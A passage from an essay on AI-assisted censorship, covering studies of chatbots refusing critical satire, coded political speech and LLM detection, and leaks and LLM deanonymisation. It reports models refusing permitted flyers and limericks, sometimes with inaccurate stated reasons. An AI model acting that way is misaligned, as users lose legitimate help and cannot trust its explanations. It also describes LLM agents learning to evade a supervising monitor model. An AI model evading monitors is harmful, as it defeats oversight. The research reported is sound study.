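The researchers then sent the same seven requests about every target to every model, five times each. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for material involving violence. The researchers sent everything in English from an Australian internet address and collected 13,524 answers.

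The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive countries. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China. Refusal rates varied widely by model. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive places and 30% about the restrictive countries, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. Flyers can bring people into the street, so this distinction between protest material and satire is similar to the one King and colleagues found among Chinese censors.

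The researchers used a small language model to sort the answers, counting a limerick as a refusal if it praised its target or mentioned nothing bad about it. On 390 test answers covering all seven requests, the model agreed with human judges 97% of the time. An LLM can therefore tell a critical limerick from a harmless one, at least when it knows who the target is and what to look for, but recognising a joke among ordinary posts is much harder.

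The two requests involving violence produced a different pattern. One asked for a limerick "depicting or endorsing violence" against the target, and the other for an argument that violence against it was justified. The models refused 94% of these requests about permissive places and 92% about restrictive countries, so companies' rules on violence seem to outweigh any sensitivity about particular governments. Grok 4 Fast wrote violent satire most often, 35% of the time. The limerick request doesn't separate depicting violence from endorsing it, although satirists often depict violence to condemn it. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have drawn the Colombian police cartoon.

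The 34% and 14% figures also rest on only two requests and ten places. After allowing for differences between models and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27. The researchers tested the models directly, without the added instructions and filters of a consumer app, and the companies have since released newer models.

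Nobody knows what caused the gap. Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to criticise the King of Thailand, citing the laws against insulting him. But an LLM's account of its own reasons is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, saying it didn't make them for any political leader, and then made all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor, writing as a member of the Board, thinks that carelessness could explain many of the effects, rather than deliberate censorship.

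Taiwan's refusal rate is a reason to doubt that the models were simply following local laws. It was the fifth-highest of the ten, although Taiwan is free and nobody there goes to prison for mocking the president. Models may have learned from their training data that anything to do with Taiwan is sensitive. Some of the caution may also be meant to protect users. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. That advice is sensible for somebody in Riyadh, but protecting users doesn't explain why a model would refuse to write a limerick for an Australian.

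*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the country more cleanly by setting the same requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government.

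The same models also refused some plain criticism, although they could tell criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. A Chinese chatbot may therefore decline to write a complaint that a Chinese censor in 2011 would have left online. The comparison between Chinese and American models as groups was much less certain. The 18-percentage-point gap in how specifically they refused political requests could have been due to chance, and it vanished when the researchers left out two American models.

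Despite the refusals, AI makes satire much easier and faster to produce. The models in the Board's study carried out about two-thirds of the requests for critical material about restrictive countries, each within seconds. A parent who can't draw can describe the headmaster and the lobster to an image generator and get twenty versions in a morning. A filter that looks for copies of known images might catch none of them. They would be harder to make in China, because the chatbots available there have the filters that Ablove and colleagues found.

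Audiences may also learn less from satire that is easy to make. When somebody had to draw each cartoon and risk being caught with it, a wall covered in them showed that many people despised the headmaster. If one man can make a thousand in an afternoon, the number no longer shows this, and parents would have to look at who is forwarding them. The man may also lose his deniability. A cartoon of someone eating lobster is ambiguous, but the request that produced it might read "draw our headmaster as a glutton who steals the children's lunch money". If the company keeps that request and the police ask for it, he can no longer say he only wanted a picture of a man eating lobster.

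## Coded speech

The parents' nickname for their headmaster, "the chef", works only while enough of them know it and the censors do not.

### From coinage to blocking

One of China's best-known codes began with an official slogan. Under Hu Jintao, who led the country from 2002 to 2012, the Communist Party promoted a "harmonious society", and internet users began saying that censors had "harmonised" a deleted post. When websites started filtering the word, users switched to "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Mandarin.

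In January 2009 the government launched a campaign against vulgar material online. Pranksters soon added an animal called the grass mud horse to Baidu's online encyclopedia. Its Chinese name, *cao ni ma*, is harmless in writing, but with different tones it is an obscene insult about the listener's mother. In one video, over footage of alpacas, a children's choir sang about the horses driving the river crabs off their grassland. More than a million people watched the video, and shops sold toy grass mud horses. In March the authorities reportedly told websites to stop promoting the creature.

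By then foreign newspapers had explained the alpaca joke, so it hid nothing. People still used it because posting an alpaca showed what they thought of censorship. Reposting Ai Fen's interview in Elvish did the same in 2020.

Few codes spread widely. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected coded phrases from Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses, where some customers hide complaints inside friendly or meaningless wording. "Newspaper eat", for example, means that the food is bad, because the Chinese words sound like "not tasty" when said quickly. Of the 184 phrases, 111 appeared only once. The most common appeared 102 times, but it is only a cute way of writing the word "of". Restaurant reviews are very different from political speech, but political codes probably also disappear early because nobody else picks them up. Wan and colleagues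 argue that funny, memorable codes spread most easily and hide their meaning less well as they spread.

Some coded speech ends up in court. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, the city's government announced that the protest slogan "Liberate Hong Kong, revolution of our times" implied support for independence. Protesters shortened it to the initials of its Cantonese syllables, GFHG SDGM, and some held up blank sheets of paper. Police arrested several people at one such protest in a shopping centre that July. A year later, in the first trial under the law, the judges heard expert witnesses on what the slogan meant and ruled that it could incite secession. A code that everybody in a city understands may get past a keyword list, but it gives little protection in court, where experts can explain its meaning.

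The use of blank paper in protest spread to mainland China in November 2022. On the 24th a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed COVID-19 restrictions for trapping them. Two days later students in Nanjing stood on their university's steps holding blank sheets, and by the next night crowds in Shanghai and Beijing were doing the same. The protests acted out the Soviet joke about the blank leaflets. Anyone who had followed the news could work out what the sheets meant without being taught a code.

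Weibo blocked a hashtag about the "white paper exercise" almost at once, but the crowds had already gathered. A code for a protest may need to work for only a weekend, whereas parents who want to discuss their headmaster's spending need one that lasts all term.

### Reach and collateral damage

Two trade-offs limit what a code can do. One is that the harder it is to decipher, the fewer citizens understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, put this into a formula. If U is the share of readers who understand a disguised message and D is the chance that software detects it, the writer wants to make

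U × (1 − D)

as large as possible. More disguise lowers D, but it lowers U too.

The table applies the formula to a post about the headmaster that 10,000 people would see if it stayed up. All the figures are illustrative.

| How the post refers to him | Readers who understand | Chance of surviving a keyword filter | People informed, on average | Chance of surviving a model that reads context | People informed, on average |
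|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 5% | 500 | 1% | 100 |
| "The chef", a nickname known across town | 70% | 40% | 2,800 | 10% | 700 |
| A joke among one class's parents | 10% | 90% | 900 | 60% | 600 |
| A private cipher | 1% | 99% | 99 | 95% | 95 |

The town-wide nickname is easily the best choice against the keyword filter. Against the better software, a quarter as many people learn from it, and it is barely ahead of the joke that one class shares. The parents can still talk, but they have a reason to move to smaller groups, where fewer people learn about the school's food.

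The censor also faces a trade-off, because the more ordinary a code's words are, the more innocent speech he must delete to block it. Chinese internet users have long written "May 35th" for 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. No such date exists, so a platform can block the phrase and remove almost no unrelated posts. Candle emoji are harder to block without deleting innocent posts, because people also use them to celebrate birthdays and mourn earthquake victims. Weibo has at times removed the candle emoji around the anniversary and restored it afterwards, which limits the disruption to a few days.

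Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 20,000 posts a day on some platform mention a chef and that 100 of them mean the headmaster. Blocking the word would delete 199 innocent posts for every coded one. Each post has a 0.5% chance of being coded, so even the platform in the earlier calculation, which deletes anything with more than a 1% chance of breaking the rules, would not block the word.

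Suppose the platform then adopts a model that reads the whole post. The model catches 90 of the 100 coded posts and wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,900, or 398 posts. A flagged post has an 18% chance of being coded, which is high enough for the platform to delete all 488. The word "chef" had protected the parents only because the earlier software couldn't distinguish their coded posts from ordinary posts about chefs.

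### What models can read

In 2024 and early 2025 the models were fairly easy to fool. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) found that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, recognised some Chinese insults that users had disguised as similar-sounding words but had trouble when emoji replaced words. *Lost in Pronunciation* tested models on 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote. The best of them, o3-mini, missed 114 of the 250 disguised insults and wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless comments. GPT-4o took one comment literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind", though in Chinese it sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy".

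GPT-4o missed 125 insults instead of 141 when it also received the pronunciation of each comment. To detect disguised insults, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, looked up words that sounded like known insults, then used the rest of the sentence to judge which word the writer meant.

In the most recent test, *CIBuzzBench*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six much stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to explain 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords in English. Several of the researchers work at the People's Public Security University of China or Beijing Police College. Human judges gave the explanations an average of about 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and Gemini scored highest, with 4.1 when the instructions were in English. The models did worst on sound-based puns, irony, metaphor and euphemism, which political codes mostly rely on.

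The models were even worse at deciding whether a term was an attack on somebody. On the harmful terms, the six models' average F1 was under 60. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of its targets and flags little else. One harmful term, "4000+", is a curse on someone's whole family. GPT-5.5 explained it correctly but, like three other models, classed it as harmless.

This test probably understates how well the models would do on a platform, because they saw each term alone, whereas a censor's software can read the surrounding conversation. But it may overstate how well they would handle new codes, because all the terms came from websites that explain slang, and the models may have met many of them in training. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised GPT-5.5's score for explanations from 3.1 to 4.0 on a sample of the terms.

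*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) also found that instructions affect accuracy. The researchers gave three models 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained disguised wording. GPT-5.4 judged 79% of the posts correctly with a basic instruction and 84% when the instruction also described eleven general ways people hide meaning. On 800 of Wan and colleagues' Chinese reviews, the same change raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 58% to 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 81%. Older kinds of classifier reached only 68% on the English posts when tested on search terms that had not appeared in training.

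With the fuller instruction, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded phrases in the English posts instead of 48%, but the share of its findings that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues say that such a detector might suit a first screening but should not delete posts by itself.

Codes are also rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than these tests suggest. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. When they tested models, about one review in nine was coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At the same error rates on ordinary reviews, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The true figure might be higher, because the test deliberately included uncoded reviews that looked coded.

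Models still struggle most with coded speech that uses ordinary words. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that models often misread coded phrases that also had a plausible literal meaning or that depended on local knowledge. In one message, "djs" stood for David Jones, an Australian department store, but the model guessed that it had something to do with discounts. Models could sometimes read odd spellings and stray symbols correctly, given enough context.

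Fillies and colleagues measured both sides of their formula with seven models, using 20 false statements about COVID-19 that they disguised in seven ways and to five degrees. More disguise generally made the statements harder to detect and to understand. When they replaced words with unrelated code words, every model stopped recovering the original wording before it stopped flagging the statement, so the disguise would confuse a reader who didn't know the code before it got past the censor. But the study used models in place of human readers. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that people who share a history can follow much heavier disguise, and they plan to test human readers.

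### Software that invents codes

Models can also coin codes. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, set up two LLM agents to talk while a third, acting as the platform, watched for banned subjects. In one scenario the agents had to arrange the illegal sale of a pet. The simulation ran as follows:

1. Each agent chose some strategies for avoiding detection and some for making itself clear.
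2. The two agents exchanged up to five rounds of messages, and the supervising model stopped them if it noticed a violation.
3. If they finished, the researchers checked whether each agent had understood what the other wanted to say.
4. The agents reviewed what had gone wrong, then combined and altered their strategies for the next attempt.

Across 50 attempts, the agents generally learned to talk longer and get more information across, though not steadily. The best pair, running on GPT-4o, averaged 136 of a possible 250 exchanges in the pet scenario. Forty Chinese-speaking readers rated a sample of the successful conversations, and their ratings averaged at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how easily they grasped the hidden meaning.

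The supervisor, however, remained the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, in every attempt, while the agents it was watching kept improving. A real platform would study the conversations it had missed and update its software, so the simulation shows that models can invent disguises but gives little evidence of how long the disguises would last.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar contest in *CHILLGuard* to improve a filter that screens what users ask Chinese chatbots. Its 31 banned categories include eight under "Violations of Core Socialist Values". They had a model rewrite real requests with puns, allusions and irony, which produced 109,312 new examples. They then trained the filter, trained the rewriting model on the examples that had fooled the filter, and retrained the filter on the new rewrites. On the "Core Socialist Values" categories, the largest version of the filter scored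 an F1 of 90.7, compared with 84.7 when trained without the first batch of rewritten examples.

The test questions came from the same process as the training examples, so the high score mostly shows that the filter can recognize machine-written puns. On five sets of prompts compiled by other researchers, it scored between 56 and 85. Chatbot requests also differ from social media posts, which come with replies, pictures and an audience that understands the joke.

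### Whether invention can outrun the machine

Law thinks that human ingenuity can still get around the software. He argues that AI can't censor ideas it wasn't trained on, and gives the example of the blank paper, to which he says the government was slow to react. He also doubts that foreign posts can replace the training examples that repression removes, because people inside China write about politics differently. He expects new slogans to work best during unrest, when censors have the most to read.

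He therefore advises Chinese people on open platforms such as X to write as plainly as they can. If they use the puns that people use at home, censors can collect the puns and train software on them.

The advice to post in plain language abroad is easy to follow but probably achieves little. Wang and colleagues took their 3,001 buzzwords, with explanations, largely from public Chinese websites, so plain posts abroad keep little out of such datasets. Yu and colleagues used posts from X, Quora and Weibo to write some of their training examples and had a model supply the wordplay in others. Some people abroad also write in code to protect relatives in China, whom plain speech would put at risk.

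The opposing view is that a model can infer the meaning of an unfamiliar code from context, so every code will stop working sooner. Firoozfar and colleagues found some support for this. About 15% of the coded phrases in their English posts combined two or more familiar kinds of disguise, which suggests that new codes are sometimes mixtures of existing techniques.

Whether a code gets past automated censorship depends largely on how people learn what it means. Blank paper spread across China as a protest symbol in a weekend because strangers could work out its meaning from the news, and a model given the same news could probably work it out too. A nickname that parents agreed on at the school gate should still get past the model, but strangers won't understand it either. If this is right, software will do the most damage to codes that work across a whole country and the least to those that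 work in a village or a school. It would therefore protect a minister from coded criticism more than it would a headmaster.

Even a model that understood all coded speech wouldn't remove every delay in censorship. A model can recognise that a student holding a blank sheet of paper is protesting, but somebody still has to decide that blank paper is now forbidden, and for a few hours in November 2022 that may have been the harder step. A platform could avoid the wait by setting its software to hold back anything that looks like a new protest symbol, but the software would then make many more mistakes.

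These tests are inconclusive because none of them used political codes on the day they were coined. The most useful measurement would be how long platforms took to block new codes before and after adopting LLMs.

### Blue birds in Taipei

Protesters in Taiwan, where speech is free, had the opposite instinct to Law's. In May 2024 more than 100,000 people demonstrated in Taipei against a plan to expand parliament's investigative powers, which they said would weaken checks and balances. Instead of naming Qingdao East Road, where they were gathering, protesters wrote *qingniao*, or "blue bird", which looks and sounds similar in Chinese. Meta had announced that February that its platforms would show users less political content, and *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (Weener and Chang, 2026) describes the protesters' wording as a way around a company's moderation, not a state's.

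The code soon became the movement's name. Another pun turned "East Road" into "winter deer", and supporters used image generators to draw birds and deer. Opponents responded with images of eagles eating blue birds and of toads, which mocked President Lai because his surname sounds like part of a word for toad. The blue bird became a symbol of group identity, as the grass mud horse had, but without a censor's order prompting it.

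Nobody knows whether the pun got round Meta's ranking. Weener and Chang collected 62,321 posts from Threads, Meta's rival to X, by searching for the word "bluebird", so they had no posts with the street's plain name to compare. They report that posts attacking the governing party got 28% more views than posts attacking its main rival, the Kuomintang, while posts attacking the Kuomintang got 45% more reposts. They take this as a sign that Threads' algorithm and its users favoured different things. But there were about a third more posts attacking the governing party, so if the 28% refers to total views, those posts got slightly fewer views on average than posts attacking the Kuomintang.

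The protesters also depended less on their code than people in China do, because they could say the same thing openly elsewhere. The movement later campaigned in plain words for the recall of up to 31 legislators, and voters rejected every recall in 2025.

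## Leaks and the people inside the system

Satire and coded speech can spread only what somebody already knows. The parents can joke about lobster all term, but to prove that the school paid for it they need the invoices, which are in the kitchen office. A leak needs an insider who has seen the evidence, is willing to pass it on, can get it out, and finds somebody to publish it. In Wuhan, Ai Fen had the laboratory report and a phone, and Li Wenliang's classmates published the leak against his wishes.

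Much of what outsiders know about Chinese censorship also came from insiders. Journalists and others passed on the instructions that Tai counted, and people in the industry gave Australia's ABC the Douyin manual. Automated enforcement reduces the number of insiders, changes what they see at work, and gives their employers better ways to identify leakers.

### A censor at Weibo

Liu Lipeng, who later explained the work of Douyin's censors to the ABC, became a censor at Weibo in 2011, soon after leaving college. In Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up*, he says he expected to look for hate speech and pornography. According to Yi-Ling Liu's *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (2026), each censor got through about 3,000 posts an hour. Most of Liu Lipeng's colleagues had no Weibo account and didn't care what anybody wrote.

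On 23 July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. A passenger posted a plea for help within minutes, and users reposted it more than 100,000 times in ten hours. Others posted descriptions of missing relatives. Propaganda officials told the media, "Do not question. Do not elaborate. Do not associate," but the censors couldn't keep up with the posts. A week later the premier promised an inquiry, and the government eventually admitted "serious design flaws". Liu Lipeng, one of the censors, had spent those days deleting demands for answers. Afterwards he sometimes let through posts he knew broke the rules.

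By 2013 Liu had almost stopped censoring, according to the novelist Murong Xuecun's *Me and My Censor* (Made in China Journal, 2025). For four months he let three or four thousand posts pile up and then released them all with one click. He also restored accounts that Weibo had frozen and copied the files in which each shift passed its orders to the next.

That May, while Liu was completing his resignation, Weibo cancelled Murong's own account, which had nearly four million followers. The order had come from too high up for Liu to reverse it quietly. Instead, on his last day, he copied two screenshots of the account's management page, which gave the reason for each deletion and named the official behind the cancellation. He picked an unremarkable businessman from Murong's followers as a go-between and emailed him the images from an internet café. When the businessman asked whether Murong could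 publish them, Liu said yes after estimating that at least 300 or 400 people had access to that page.

The screenshots exposed a senior censorship official named Peng Bo. Murong attacked him in an essay and later threatened to investigate him for corruption. Peng was worried enough to have a Weibo editor call Murong six times in two hours to talk him out of it. But Murong's new account was gone by then, and Peng's career went on as before. A court eventually sentenced Peng to 14 years in prison for taking bribes. Nothing connects the sentence to the leak, and Murong suspects that Xi had decided Peng wasn't loyal enough.

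Liu then moved to a streaming company, where he saved more than a million characters of censorship orders over four years. He now edits them for China Digital Times, which publishes them.

Both accounts rest largely on Liu's memory, and they disagree about his pay and the size of his team. But Murong received the screenshots and has published them. An unnamed former Weibo employee also gave several hundred pages of censors' logs like those Liu describes to the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, for its report *The business of censorship* (2016).

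### Counting insiders

Liu felt safe because so many other people could have done it. A large staff also makes it likelier that somebody will. If each of N insiders leaks in a given year with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person leaks with probability p = 0.001, the chance that all of 1,000 people keep quiet is 0.999^1000, or 0.37, so the chance of a leak is 63%. It is about 5% with 50 insiders and 30% with the 350 or so people who could open Murong's page. For 50 insiders to have a 63% chance of a leak, each would have to be about 20 times as likely to leak.

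The figure of 0.001 is only illustrative, but it may not be far off. Liu was one leaker among roughly 200 colleagues over about three years, or one per 600 years of work, which would make p about 0.0017. This overestimates the average because essays get written only about offices where someone leaked, though the estimate may also be biased downward because careful leakers are never discovered.

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but people in the same office read the same news. The Wenzhou train crash upset people across China at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no insider would leak, and in the tenth a scandal gives each insider a 1% chance of leaking. The average is still 0.001 a year, but all the leaks would come in scandal years.

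| People with access | Chance of a leak if they decide independently | Chance of a leak if only a scandal moves them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 350 | 30% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 4% |

In the last column, replacing 950 of 1,000 censors with software cuts the chance of a leak by a little over half, rather than by more than nine-tenths. The true effect probably lies between the two columns. In an ordinary year, then, a regime is protected mainly because nobody is angry enough to leak, and a large staff adds little risk.

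The formula also counts leaks without considering how much each one reveals. For example, a system might have 1,000 censors who can each see 1% of the files and 50 engineers who can each see all of them. The censors produce one leak a year on average, containing 1% of the files. The engineers produce one leak every 20 years, containing all of them. Averaged over time, the engineers leak five times as much. But if the public relies on the engineers, it may wait two decades to learn anything, and by then most of the officials concerned will have retired.

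Access logs make leakers easier to identify. If Weibo's system had recorded every viewing, and only 12 people had opened Murong's page that week, Liu would have been one of 12 suspects instead of one of 350. Someone who expects to be one of 12 is also less likely to leak, so p falls along with N. A company with only 50 insiders can also vet each of them.

Automation probably makes insiders less willing to leak, too. Liu changed his mind because his job was to read what people wrote after the crash. An engineer who watches a classifier's error rate may never see the girl with the big front teeth. Human reviewers will still read the posts the software can't settle, but they will see fewer of the plain ones. However, the rules will be easier for insiders to copy. Liu needed four years to collect a million characters of orders, whereas a company that censors with an LLM has to write its rules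 down in one place, in ordinary sentences.

### Enforcers who look away

Censors can weaken censorship without leaking anything. Liu did it by clicking "pass". Other censors and officers may work slowly, refuse an order, or describe their work in public later. In 2023 a censor from a major Chinese platform, calling herself Blowfish Princess, described her routine on a dissident's YouTube channel, according to Global Voices' *Confessions from a Chinese censorship worker* (2023).

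In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies' repression has been limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because people will go only so far in treating others inhumanely. He argues that AI would remove that limit. He also worries that democracies' safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on citizens could fail if only a handful of people are needed to operate the tools. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also lists AI companies among the dangers, which he admits is awkward for somebody who runs one.

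There is some historical support for his argument. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. But a court-martial jailed him, the army went in under other officers, and the massacre took place. One person's refusal rarely stops a government that can replace them, but refusals matter more when there are many, or when a ruler fears there will be many.

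Political scientists call this the principal–agent problem. A principal, here the ruler, depends on agents whose interests differ from his and whose work he can't fully observe. Feldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that AI helps autocrats solve this problem of loyalty and costs less than older kinds of surveillance. Molly Roberts, who worked with King and Pan on the study of deleted posts, makes a similar point in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex. A government could use machines to learn what is going on instead of relying on people, who have careers to protect.

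To a ruler, Amodei's safeguard is therefore a defect in his staff, and its results aren't always humane. The propaganda department that Pan and Chen studied used its discretion to hide complaints about its own bosses. In Zhengzhou, the inspectors said that officials had turned the depositors' health codes red without authorisation. One of Liu's colleagues at Weibo jumped up in delight when he found the account of Wang Dan, a student leader exiled after 1989. A manager came from Beijing to give him 400 yuan, and the other censors cheered. Software that replaced all these people would remove the cruel and corrupt ones as well as the merciful.

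Automation would also remove small acts of mercy that nobody notices. If men at the railway station had had to stop the 1,317 Zhengzhou depositors one at a time, and each had looked away once in twenty times, about 66 depositors would have got through. The five officials who changed the health codes might have spared everyone by refusing, but only if all five had been willing to lose their jobs or at least one had told somebody in time. Relying on people can limit censorship even when they aren't sympathetic. After the Wenzhou crash, most censors deleted posts as fast as they could, but there were too few of them to keep the public from learning a great deal.

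It is uncertain how far any of this has gone. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan (about $198 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. He says it is unclear whether AI has reduced that cost and expects people to remain part of the system for the foreseeable future. Roberts expects citizens to adapt as they have to earlier technologies. Jennifer Pan, the third researcher on the deleted-posts study, points out in the same interview that AI also produces far more material for governments to sort through, so she doesn't know whether it will make their work easier. These doubts about surveillance as a whole are reasonable, but they are not reasons to expect a classifier to let a post through on purpose.

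### Leaks without a willing leaker

The dataset of articles that an LLM had to sort for "public opinion monitoring" was exposed by accident. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, discovered it, according to China Media Project. He gave a sample to TechCrunch, whose *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* reports that the dataset was in an unsecured search database, with entries as recent as December 2024.

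Somebody had left the dataset unsecured, which can happen however loyal the staff are. Automation makes such mistakes more likely to matter because it requires companies to gather their rules and examples in one place and connect them to other computers. But a file found this way comes with nobody to explain it. Liu could tell Murong what the screenshots were and where they came from, while nobody has come forward to do the same for the dataset.

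Enforcers can also reveal their work by using another company's AI. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that somebody, probably in China, had used its models to monitor social media for calls to protest about human rights and to forward them to the Chinese government, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI could see this because the work ran on its service, whereas a censor who runs a Chinese model on his own machines leaves no such record with a foreign company.

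The largest leak came from a contractor. Geedge Networks, founded in 2018, sells filtering systems modelled on the Great Firewall, the set of filters that controls internet traffic between China and the rest of the world. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and a related state laboratory called MESA appeared online in September 2025, some 500 of them in a single software archive. The security company S2W infers from the timestamps that somebody took the files in late November 2024. It isn't publicly known whether that was an employee or a hacker.

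InterSecLab, an internet freedom group, spent nine months with a consortium of journalists and researchers indexing, translating and analysing the files. It found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it couldn't identify. Geedge's systems inspect the contents of internet traffic, monitor mobile phone users in real time, and let a government set different rules for different regions.

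Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) also reports, based on the files, that Geedge's staff in China managed the systems remotely and that the company shared data about its clients' internet users with students at the MESA laboratory. In Xinjiang, it tested software that maps a person's contacts from their apps, groups and browsing. Another feature sent an alert when a chosen person changed SIM card, called abroad or used a tool to get around the filters. Kazakhstan's president was promoting a "state that listens" to its citizens when he became Geedge's first foreign client.

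One company's files exposed the systems of several governments. In the arithmetic above, Geedge's staff correspond to the 50 engineers who can see everything. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) later studied the company's main firewall in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. The newsletter Risky Business reports that academics matched this firewall to one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million web domains from the files to compare with the lists censorship researchers use in their tests.

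The files also identify individuals. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1* describes documents that kept the usernames, employers and edits of the engineers and officials who had worked on them. Evidence of consequences has been harder to find. According to the files, Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar with Danish, Norwegian and British investors, had Geedge's equipment in its data centre. The company denied helping with censorship. The French group Thales, whose licensing software Geedge used, said its product had nothing to do with surveillance.

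Other contractors besides Geedge have lost control of their files. The hacking company I-Soon and the Chinese police both began investigating how I-Soon's documents got out, according to the security company HarfangLab. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* covers a third company, Knownsec, whose main clients included police bureaus and military research institutes. Governments that buy surveillance from companies depend on those companies to secure their own servers.

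### Finding the author

AI also helps people trying to identify a source. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, had an LLM summarise what each person had written, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The process cost $1 to $4 per person.

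These people were easier to find than most because they hadn't been hiding. The agent did worse on two smaller sets of Reddit users, where it named between 25% and 52% of them. In a more realistic test on transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details, it named 9 of 33 scientists, as far as Lermen and colleagues could check.

False alarms protect anonymous writers less than they protect people in a mass scan, because the software can decline to guess. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit accounts with one another. They calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could be set so that 90% of its guesses were right, though it would then find only about 9% of the matches. That might still satisfy a government that wants a few arrests.

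Newer models may need only one text to identify its author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models unpublished anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, named the author of 55% of 15,000 reviews. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Its success depended on how much of a person's writing had been in its training data. Academics publish a lot, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to a kitchen worker who has posted almost nothing online.

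An employer already has its workers' emails and could give them to a model as writing samples. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that an agent attributing news articles did best when it also had a database to consult. An employer also has a short list of suspects. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether a model could tell which of five researchers in the same field had written a new scientific paper from its title and abstract. The model was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty human researchers managed only 11%, which is below chance and so a poor baseline. The study used older models, and current ones would probably do better.

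An employer may sack a suspected leaker on weak evidence, such as a 42% guess. The rule for deleting doubtful posts also applies to staff. If a company thinks keeping a leaker is five times as bad as sacking an innocent employee, it will sack anyone with more than about a 17% chance of being guilty. With five equally likely suspects, at 20% each, it sacks all five. If a model instead gives one of them a 42% chance of guilt and the others about 15% each, the company sacks only that one, who is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

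On Chinese platforms the state seldom needs AI to identify an author, because the platforms already have the records. Murong's screenshots included his phone number and IP address. AI identification matters most when the state can't get those records, as with a post on a foreign site or an unsigned account in a foreign newspaper.

### What still protects a source

Software can also disguise a writer's style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to profile a person's style from a few samples and then rewrite that person's text without its telltale features. On blogs and reviews, this cut the F1 scores of authorship-attribution software by 60–70% while preserving the meaning. Zhang and Zhang also made authors harder to identify by rewriting their texts. Desai and colleagues, who tested the newest models, call the available defences limited.

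Rewriting a leak hides the source's writing style but not what the source knows. Gloire and Mitra attribute their model's success to which problems researchers choose and how they frame them, and a paraphrase would preserve both. If only three people attended a meeting, an account of it points to those three however it is worded. A source who uses a commercial chatbot to do the rewriting may also leave a copy of the draft with the company that runs it.

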